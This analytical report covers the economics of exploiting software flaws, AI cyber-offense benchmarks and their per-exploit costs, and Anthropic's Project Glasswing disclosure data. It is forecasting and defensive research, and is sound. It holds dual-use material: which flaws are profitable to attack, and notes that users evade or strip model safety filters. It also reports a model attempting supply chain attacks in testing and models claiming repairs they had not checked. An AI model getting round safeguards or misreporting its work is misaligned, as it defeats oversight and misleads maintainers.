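Content management systems made up one-third of VulnCheck's early-2026 count, a larger share than in the past. Garrity noted that attackers targeted Drupal, Ghost and Kentico as well as WordPress plugins. Most websites are worth little to an attacker, but there are a great many, and anyone can connect to them.

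Network edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, sit between an organization's network and the internet, so each one can give an attacker a way into a whole company. CyberScoop reported that attackers also favor them because much of their code has barely changed in a decade and because attackers have copies of it that they search automatically. Edge devices made up 191 of the 672 products (28%) with newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 data. In Aviatrix's analysis, VPN and network products made up 16.9% of CISA's catalog, almost as much as Windows (17.6%), which runs on far more machines.

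These figures count different things and shouldn't be added together. The third refers to flaws and the 28% to products.

AI products are a newer target and account for 28 of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026. These products often hold passwords and keys for other services, so even a flaw in a tool with a modest number of users can be valuable to attackers.

### Criminals, state groups and opportunists

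Criminals attacking at scale care most about how many systems they can reach and how cheaply they can turn access into money. Allodi and colleagues reported that mass attackers usually build on exploits from a shared pool, often bought on underground markets, so a single reliable exploit can serve many criminals. Mass attackers also tend to avoid flaws that require a victim to do something, because that makes detection more likely.

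State groups often choose a target first and then look for a way in, so a flaw in a program with few users can be valuable to them if one of those users is a foreign ministry. Rapid7 saw Russian groups target network edge devices and Iranian groups target industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as power plants and factories. State groups also reuse what they know. Rapid7 described North Korea's Lazarus group as keen students of exploits for AFD, a Windows component in which researchers have repeatedly found flaws.

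Opportunists copy public exploit code. CyberScoop reported that React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, had 236 working public exploits within a month of its disclosure. But much of the exploit code posted publicly doesn't work. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) found that VulnCheck accepted about 45% of new supposed exploits posted on GitHub in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous two years. VulnCheck most often rejected posts because they contained no exploit, and many of these were AI-generated summaries. Counting such posts as exploits would make a flaw look more useful to opportunists than it is.

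The three groups often want the same flaws. VulnCheck linked the four SharePoint flaws to 29 threat groups and 18 kinds of ransomware, with some overlap. In a comparison on Vulners, a vulnerability database, the flaws used most often by hacking groups, malware and ransomware differ slightly.

### If exploits become nearly free

An invented example shows which decisions a cheaper exploit would change. It leaves out the costs of running the attack and of detection.

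| Product with the flaw | Reachable systems | Share compromised | Earnings per system | Profit if the exploit costs $20,000 | Profit if it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare program | 10 | 50% | $5 | −$19,975 | −$75 |
| Website plugin | 2,000 | 50% | $5 | −$15,000 | $4,900 |
| VPN gateway | 5,000 | 10% | $2,000 | $980,000 | $999,900 |

Only the plugin flaw changes from a loss to a profit. The VPN flaw was already worth using, and the rare program still has too few users to be worth attacking. If turning 1,000 hacked websites into money costs $6,000 in labor, the plugin flaw isn't worth using either, unless AI does that work too.

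Cheap exploits could also weaken detection that relies on rules for known exploits, because attackers could replace each exploit as soon as defenders learn to block it. Intruders' next steps are harder to hide because, as Aviatrix pointed out, almost all intruders need to connect back to their own servers to download tools or stay in control. Faster patching would also help. In the work-averse model, a higher patching rate lengthens the wait for a new exploit, because attackers have less time to earn back its cost.

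The argument that many unused flaws will become worth using rests partly on history. Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* reported that the number of exploited remote-code flaws in the company's products fell 70% from 2010 to 2013, and credited defenses that made exploits harder to write. If those defenses reduced exploitation, making exploits easier to write could increase it. The Internet Explorer and SharePoint cases also suggest that attackers will use an extra flaw when it takes little extra work.

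Old exploits still work on many machines, so attackers have little need for a different flaw. WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reported that fewer than half of the business computers in a Microsoft sample had installed an update within two weeks of its release.

AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws in Microsoft's products, which offers a partial test of whether attackers exploit more flaws when more are published. So far, exploitation hasn't risen with the number of published flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws through November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure, but the number marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21, or from about 1.9% of the total to 0.4%.

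The test is limited because more than 60% of the year's Microsoft flaws came out between September and November, so attackers have had little time to use them. Microsoft's marks also mainly reflect attacks known when the patch comes out. CISA added 41 Microsoft flaws to its catalog in 2026, so at least 20 were either from earlier years or not among the 21. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) makes a similar point about a month in which attackers were already using only one of about 1,090 new Microsoft flaws. It interprets this as a sign of fewer zero-days, not less exploitation, because AI is better at working backward from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software.

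The evidence so far fits the view that attackers have enough zero-days for Microsoft products. It is much less informative about patched flaws, or about plugins and other moderately popular software, where a cheap exploit is more likely to make an unprofitable attack profitable. Those are the places to look for an early effect of AI. Another sign would be attackers using several unrelated flaws in the same software version. Under the work-averse model, they have little reason to do this while exploits are expensive.

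### A checklist for a batch of flaws

Someone judging whether a batch of newly found flaws resembles the ones attackers use could ask:

1. How many systems run the software, and can attackers reach them from the internet? Few reachable systems usually means little criminal interest, though a state group may need only one.
2. Does an attack require a login, a click or unusual conditions?
3. What does the attacker gain? Full control, passwords or a way into a larger network is worth far more than a crash.
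4. Does the exploit work reliably on systems as people actually set them up?
5. Do attackers already have a working exploit for the same version? If so, they have less reason to use another, unless it costs almost nothing or works on systems that have the earlier patch.
6. Have attackers targeted this product, or this type of flaw, before?
7. How quickly do operators patch?

A forecaster can start from the average share of flaws that are exploited and raise or lower it based on a flaw's traits. Multiplying by a separate factor for each trait would exaggerate the result, because the traits overlap. For example, severity scores already reflect whether an attack needs a login or a click.

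The flaws described in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) show how the checklist works. Microsoft researchers used AI to help find the bugs and demonstrated eight exploits that give full control of a computer to someone who already has limited access. Linux runs on a huge number of machines, and full control is valuable, so the eight do well on the first part of question 1 and on question 3. But an attacker can't use them to break in from the internet, so their appeal depends on how many intruders already have limited access to unpatched Linux machines and lack an easier way to take full control.

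## Reading AI benchmarks for finding and exploiting flaws

If cheaper exploits make more flaws worth attacking, a forecaster needs to know how much AI has reduced the cost of developing them. The main public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Security benchmarks cover different stages of an attack, from using a known flaw to crash a program to taking over a simulated company network. A model can do well at one stage and fail at the next, and most of the tests are easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others.

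### What the main benchmarks measure

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has already described. It includes 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model gets the source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it crashes the version from before the fix and doesn't crash the version after it, which is good evidence that it triggers the described flaw.

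*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find a flaw, trigger it and repair it when they are given the code but no description of the flaw. It has 920 tasks from 139 projects. A model passes if its input crashes the program, its patch stops the crash and the program still passes its ordinary tests, even if the flaw isn't the one on record.

Two smaller benchmarks use flaws that people found in real systems:

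- CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws. A model scores 1 if it achieves any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading private files, and 0 otherwise. The best agents exploited 13% at launch, according to Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 tasks without giving the model a description or the source code, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, so OpenAI's scores can't be compared with the 13%.
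- BountyBench has 40 flaws from 25 systems, all from bug-bounty programs, and scores finding, exploiting and repairing them separately. Weighting the results by the size of each bounty gives a score in dollars. A bounty reflects what a report was worth to the company, which may be very different from what an attacker could earn.

Another benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures simulated theft from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models eight attempts at each of 12 contracts that thieves had exploited in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Much of the gap arose because it was the only model to exploit all 12, so a score like this can depend heavily on one or two valuable contracts.

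ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can build a complete exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and leaves V8's usual protections on. The model receives the official fix and a description of the flaw. ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of Linux. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models an input that triggers each flaw and asked them to exploit the flaw to steal a secret from the target. Another AI model checked that the exploit used the intended flaw. ExploitGym's main results are for targets with standard protections switched off.

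The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI reports how many steps a model completes and how often it takes over the whole network. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

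Scores on most of these tests have risen quickly:

| Benchmark | Early best result | Latest result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | About 20%, 2025 | Close to the maximum |
| CyberGym-E2E | 23%, models from late 2025 | 66%, GPT-5.4 |
| ExploitBench | 18 of 41 flaws fully exploited, Claude Mythos Preview, May | 100%, GPT-6 Astra, September |
| ExploitGym | 17%, Claude Mythos Preview, May | 48.5%, GPT-6 Cyber, November |
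| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 full takeovers, Claude Mythos Preview, April | 6 of 10, a later version of the same model |
| Zero Energy | No successes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 of 12, GPT-6.2 Astra, December |

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%, according to *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (Eatransform, 2026). That score may average partial credit across flaws, so GPT-5.6 Sol did not necessarily fully exploit 78.5% of them.

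GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work and released to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the benchmark's flaws can be exploited, so GPT-6 Cyber exploited roughly 70% to 80% of the exploitable ones.

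The results on ranges come from very few runs. A rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could easily be luck, though *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* presents the later version's result as a breakthrough. The difference is much clearer on Zero Energy, where AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Even so, a perfect score doesn't establish a success rate near 100%, because a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about 5% of the time.

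Tests of whether AI can find unknown flaws in websites are at an earlier stage. *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (Ifeng, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test without source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra found 32.0%. BB Arena, an independent benchmark, has 100 private web tasks with no hints or source code. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in late November, at 22.

### Triggering a flaw and exploiting it

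To get from a crash to an exploit, a model has to turn the failure into something an attacker can control. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets, using 16 checks grouped into five levels. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of three models reached a given level in at least one of three runs in May 2026.

| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
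|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a walled-off area of memory that stops a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker control of anything else. Escaping it was the hardest step for most models. GPT-5.5 ran its own code only once, in a separate test with OpenAI's coding tool.

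Mythos Preview scored 37 for triggering flaws and 18 for complete exploits, while GPT-5.5 scored 27 and zero. A benchmark that measured only triggering would make the two models look fairly similar. CyberGym measures only triggering, so a high score is good evidence that a model can confirm a reported flaw but weak evidence that it can build an attack.

ExploitBench also checks that an exploit works reliably. The grader runs each one three times and rearranges the computer's memory between runs, so an exploit that depends on a lucky guess fails. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory locations, and none earned credit for it.

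An exploit that reaches the top level still isn't ready for a real attack. An attacker has to add code that does something profitable, avoid security software and make the exploit work on browser versions that may differ from the test copy. Lee and Brumley didn't grade any of these steps, and they warned against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks.

### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

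Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and critics accused the company of exaggerating that ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to build exploits and its ability to find flaws.

For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

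Some critics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI pointed out that several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the gap. The seven-month lead applies to spring 2026, and OpenAI's models have since scored well above Mythos Preview's launch results on both exploit benchmarks.

Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many flaws organizations disclosed. Among 21 notable organizations, disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to the model to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent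 as much on them.

Epoch AI gave two examples of what earlier tools could do:

- A startup called AISLE said that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this is only modest evidence.
- Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

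Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. That could still matter a great deal, since people have to check the reports.

### Separating the model from the money

Differences in spending can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a company spends $1 million on an older model and finds 50 flaws, then spends $10 million on a new model and finds 300. The number of flaws found has risen sixfold. If the older model would have found 150 flaws with $10 million, the extra money tripled the number and the better model only doubled it.

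On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37.9% of the tasks with a limit of $10 per task and 62.6% without the limit. GPT-5.4 passed 65.9% with the limit, so it looks far better than Opus 4.6 or only slightly better, depending on which Opus result we use.

A fair test of discovery would control for several things at once:

1. Give both models identical copies of the same code. If one model goes first and people fix what it finds, the second has an emptier field to search.
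2. Use code whose flaws aren't yet public, so that the newer model can't have learned about them in training.
3. Give both models the same budget, software tools and amount of human checking.
4. Count distinct, confirmed flaws.
5. Repeat the test with several budgets, because one model may do better with $10 and the other with $1,000.

If an organization can't run both models on everything, it could assign programs to them at random.

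Researchers disagree about what "the same budget" should mean. Lee and Brumley limited the number of steps, because a dollar limit penalizes more expensive models. A step limit is better for comparing what models can do, but a dollar limit is more useful for forecasting attacks, since attackers have to pay to run the model.

OpenAI has published one comparison that controls for the testing software. Bot Mutiny reported that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol built them for 166. Better software can't explain that gap, but higher spending could explain some of it unless OpenAI also gave both models the same budget. The comparison tested exploiting flaws, so it doesn't settle the question about finding them.

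### How the tests differ from the world

Most benchmarks give the model hints. GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym fell from about 9.4% to 3.5% when it wasn't given the description of the flaw. Scores with hints therefore overstate a model's ability to find unknown flaws. They are a fairer guide to attacks on n-days, where attackers have the published description and the patch.

Models may also have seen old flaws, or even exploits for them, in their training data, in which case their scores would overstate what they can do with new flaws. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E compared models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff and found no statistically significant difference, but their samples were too small to rule one out. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% (8 of 142) of the newer ones.

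The gap was larger when OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, compared with 100% on the original. Memory could explain some of the difference, but so could the choice of flaws, because people already knew or strongly suspected that attackers could exploit the original 41. The 39% is the better starting point for a forecast about newly disclosed browser flaws.

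A benchmark score overstates success against normal systems when the target's protections are switched off. Wang, Schiller and colleagues retested the flaws that each model had exploited, with standard protections on. The number exploited fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview and from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5.

The evidence on better-protected targets is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. According to Eatransform, OpenAI concluded that the model could use unknown flaws to run code in a hardened browser if its safeguards were off. The two assessments may have used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard definition.

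Those safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with attacks. Testers usually disable them, so scores overstate what a typical user of the public version can do. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym task. Users can evade the filters, though. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that in tests of attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who evades the filters, or downloads a capable model and removes them, may get much closer to the benchmark score.

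Nobody defends the simulated networks. In the April tests, AISI had no staff responding to the attack and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that Zero Energy had no security team either, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results overstate the chance of success against a company that monitors its network, but are more accurate for small organizations that don't.

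Irregular's results suggest that this gap matters. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate on its vulnerability research and exploitation tasks rose from 85% to 100%, but the success rate at avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%.

Many benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI allows 16 attempts on its own ranges. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the task 81% of the time:

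1 − 0.90^16 ≈ 0.81

This overstates how reliable the model is on one try, which matters if a failed attempt alerts the victim. If the attacker is building an exploit on a private copy of the software, repeated attempts cost only money, so the score is fair.

Limits on time and usage have the opposite effect. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues extended ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour. Its performance on The Last Ones was also still improving when AISI's usage limit ended the runs.

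ExploitGym's scoring rule also understates ability, because it counts only exploits of the intended flaw, and an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. GPT-5.5 stole the secret in 210 tasks, but 90 of those didn't count because it had used a different flaw.

Most benchmarks don't count false alarms, so their scores overstate how useful a model is for finding flaws. Shi and colleagues saw models report successful repairs they had not checked. An automatic grader rejects such claims with almost no effort, but a maintainer may spend hours on each one. Even a real crash may not reveal a new flaw. The CyberGym runs produced 759 crashes in programs that already had the relevant fix. Only 35 still occurred in the latest versions, and after removing duplicates the researchers confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

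A benchmark score reported without costs could make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is. A model that solves 60% of tasks at $5,000 each may be less useful to a criminal than one that solves 10% at $5 each. The cheapest model on BB Arena cost $1.24 per solved task and solved nine of the 100 tasks, fewer than half as many as the top-scoring model.

### From a score to a cost

A forecast needs a quantity that someone can multiply, such as dollars per confirmed flaw or per working exploit. Converting a benchmark result into one takes five steps:

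1. State exactly what counts as a success, including which protections were on and what the model was told.
2. Add up the cost of every run, including the failures.
3. Add the cost of checking every report, including false alarms.
4. Divide by the number of distinct successes.
5. Adjust for differences from the real situation, and give a range where the size of the adjustment is unknown.

For finding flaws, steps 2 to 4 give:

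cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of all runs + cost of checking all reports) ÷ distinct confirmed flaws

CyberGym reports a test of GPT-5 on 431 open-source projects containing 1,748 programs. The model produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct new flaws. This example combines those counts with assumed costs of $10 for one run per program and $200 of an expert's time to check each crash.

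| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, including those that found nothing | 1,748 × $10 | $17,480 |
| Checking every crash | 56 × $200 | $11,200 |
| Total | | $28,680 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | $28,680 ÷ 22 | About $1,300 |

Dividing the cost of the runs by the 56 crashes would have given $312, less than a quarter of the real cost per confirmed flaw. These reports were also unusually good, since each came with a crash that anyone could reproduce. If the model had written another 500 false reports, checking them would have cost $100,000 and raised the cost per confirmed flaw to about $5,800. People's time spent checking reports would then cost far more than the AI.

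For exploits, ExploitGym shows how much the failed runs matter. Wang, Schiller and colleagues reported the average cost of successful runs and of all runs, which makes it possible to calculate the cost per exploit:

| Model | Average successful run | Average of all runs | Exploits from 898 flaws | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 |
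| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | 12 | $675 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 |

GLM-5.1 almost always fails, so it has the highest cost per exploit when failed runs are included, even though its successful runs are the cheapest. For GPT-5.5, the cost per exploit including failed runs was ten times the cost of the average successful run.

These figures are for targets with their protections off. Only 21 of GPT-5.5's exploits still worked with protections on. Dividing the same total cost by 21 gives about $1,480 per exploit, excluding the cost of the second round of tests.

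ExploitBench gives a similar figure for a harder target. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost an average of $204 each, or about $25,000 in total. It fully exploited 18 flaws, at an average cost of roughly $1,400 per flaw. For comparison, Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

An attacker's costs could be higher than the benchmark prices, which leave out the skilled work of turning an exploit into an attack. They could also be lower, because an attacker can start with the flaws that look easiest instead of trying all 898. Every cost calculated here for a working exploit is below the $5,000 that a flaw in a website plugin was worth to an attacker in the earlier invented example. Plugins are a different kind of software from the programs in these tests, but the results suggest that the cost of writing an exploit no longer protects many moderately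 valuable targets.

The cost of a single impressive run shouldn't replace these averages. Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy used about $50 of computing. The slower runs probably cost more, which would make $50 a lower limit on the typical cost of a takeover.

Every such estimate also needs a date, because the best ExploitGym score nearly tripled between May and November 2026. Costs calculated from the May results are probably too high for the newest models, unless each run has become much more expensive.

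## What has happened to the flaws AI has found

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws with its Claude models, has the most detailed public record of any large AI search. By November 2, 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 629 of them. A week later, VulnCheck knew of two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had exploited.

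VulnCheck sees these numbers as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic attributes the small number of reports and patches mainly to a shortage of people to check the findings. Google's researchers, using different data, found that AI tends to discover more serious flaws than people do.

### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic launched the project on April 7, 2026, to let selected companies and open-source groups search important software with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and outsiders can measure only that part of the work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix.

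Anthropic (2026) publishes the figures on a dashboard, along with a ledger of individual findings. At first, each entry shows little more than a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed.

Usually one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything.

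| Stage on November 2, 2026 | Findings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31% of those confirmed |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
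| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

More of the reports in the table skipped the outside check than went through it, so "usually" describes Anthropic's intended process rather than its results so far.

The findings had also led to 230 CVEs and 503 security advisories on GitHub. One finding can have both, and a few have two CVEs. Some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing anything. A flaw with only an advisory can't appear in VulnCheck's or CISA's catalog until it gets a CVE.

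### Where the findings pile up

Earlier snapshots show which stages are falling behind. The May figures come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
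|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Between early September and November 2, the models produced about 1,500 candidates a week, Anthropic and the outside firms reported about 350 a week, and maintainers patched about 26 a week. Patching had sped up slightly since the summer, when it averaged about 21 a week, but reporting had sped up far more.

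Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. That explains why so few candidates reach maintainers, but not why so few reports lead to patches. Maintainers had at least eight weeks to deal with the roughly 2,300 flaws reported by early September. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, almost three-quarters of the flaws remained unpatched in November. Some reports probably didn't deserve a patch, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

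In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). One purpose is to patch live flaws in widely used projects. The credits should help with writing patches, but people still have to review each patch.

Delay gives others time to find the same flaws. In September, Garrity counted 18 ledger entries for flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to Garrity, the startup AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Those discoveries helped defenders, but attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws, and the ledger wouldn't show it.

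### Why one count has 217 fixes and the other 629

VulnCheck's November analysis used the ledger, which marks 217 entries as "fixed." Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 findings as "patched upstream," meaning maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The 629 appear to include the 217.

The ledger's other entries suggest where the missing 412 are. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave this breakdown of its 7,349 entries:

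- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn
- 217 fixed
- 193 not yet reported

The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so the two counts seem to cover the same findings. About 412 of the 4,866 flaws that the ledger still lists as only reported have therefore probably been patched.

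Part of the delay may be deliberate, because Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that people have time to install it. But this can't easily explain the whole gap, since Anthropic had already counted 421 patches in early September and the ledger still showed only 217 in the November snapshot, eight weeks later. Garrity noted that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and suspected that nobody was reviewing it properly.

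The figure of 629 is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, and 217 is closer to what an outsider can check. VulnCheck complained that Anthropic added only 15 fixes in two months. Anthropic's own count rose by 208 over the same period, so the small increase reflects slow updates to the ledger. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse than it is, because that total includes candidates that maintainers haven't been told about and so can't fix.

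Anthropic also acknowledges that its count doesn't guarantee that many people have installed the fixes.

### How many findings are real, new and serious

The 94.2% true positive rate applies only to the 6,376 findings that the outside firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample of the candidates. The unreviewed 83% could contain many more false alarms.

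Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines true positives broadly, counting any finding that describes a real bug, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. A "won't fix" bug may be in code that attackers normally can't reach. The true-positive rate therefore measures how often the model describes a real bug, but a forecaster needs the share of findings that are new flaws with an effect on security.

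VulnCheck questioned how the rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The rate counts duplicates as successes, so the two trends are compatible. If every duplicate and withdrawn entry in the ledger had been among the 6,009 confirmed findings, removing them would leave 3,936, or 62% of those reviewed. The share would be higher if some of those entries came from findings that skipped the review, as they may have.

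The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes the jump to other researchers finding the flaws while the flaws were still in the queue. That is probably part of the reason, but a jump this large in a rarely updated ledger may also mean that Anthropic labeled a backlog of duplicates all at once.

#### Severity

In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic has published a more favorable comparison between Claude's ratings and those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. Their ratings matched on a four-level scale 88% of the time.

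The firms' ratings support Claude's on which flaws are serious. Claude rated 77% of the 1,868 critical or high, and the firms rated 76% that way. They disagreed more about which flaws are critical. The firms agreed with 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

Anthropic says Claude's ratings differ from maintainers' because many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have access to when it rates a flaw. A maintainer may also know that hardly anyone uses the affected feature. That knowledge matters more for forecasting attacks than whether a rating follows the general rules, so the maintainers' 51.3% is probably the better guide to how many of these flaws could do serious harm. But that figure comes from the small set of findings with public details, which may not be typical of the rest.

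#### The results at curl

The data-transfer program curl provides a check from outside Anthropic. Poireault reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine were still waiting for a decision. So 76% of the 25 reports with a decision weren't vulnerabilities.

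VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt the 94.2% figure. But it linked the reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched on October 8 that leaves maintainers to check the findings. If the reports did come from OSS Scanner, the curl results test the model's unreviewed findings, while the 94.2% describes findings that outside firms had examined. Curl is also a hard test because earlier searches may have left few flaws to find.

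The curl results do show that when reports skip the review, the work of checking them moves from Anthropic to volunteers. Since October 26, curl has required people to file low- and medium-severity reports as public issues. Cornelißen quoted the reason as an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Both sides in the dispute have commercial interests. Anthropic sells the models, and Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement for its own products.

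### How many AI-found flaws attackers have used

VulnCheck has twice compared AI-found flaws with its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. The first comparison, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), combined Garrity's list of Anthropic's discoveries with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which also tracks flaws found with AI. The second, in November, covered only CVEs that Garrity could attribute to Anthropic.

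| Group | Flaws | Exploited | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws attributed to AI, mid-2026 | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| Flaws credited to Anthropic, November 9 | 442 | 2 | 0.45% | 0.1% to 1.6% |

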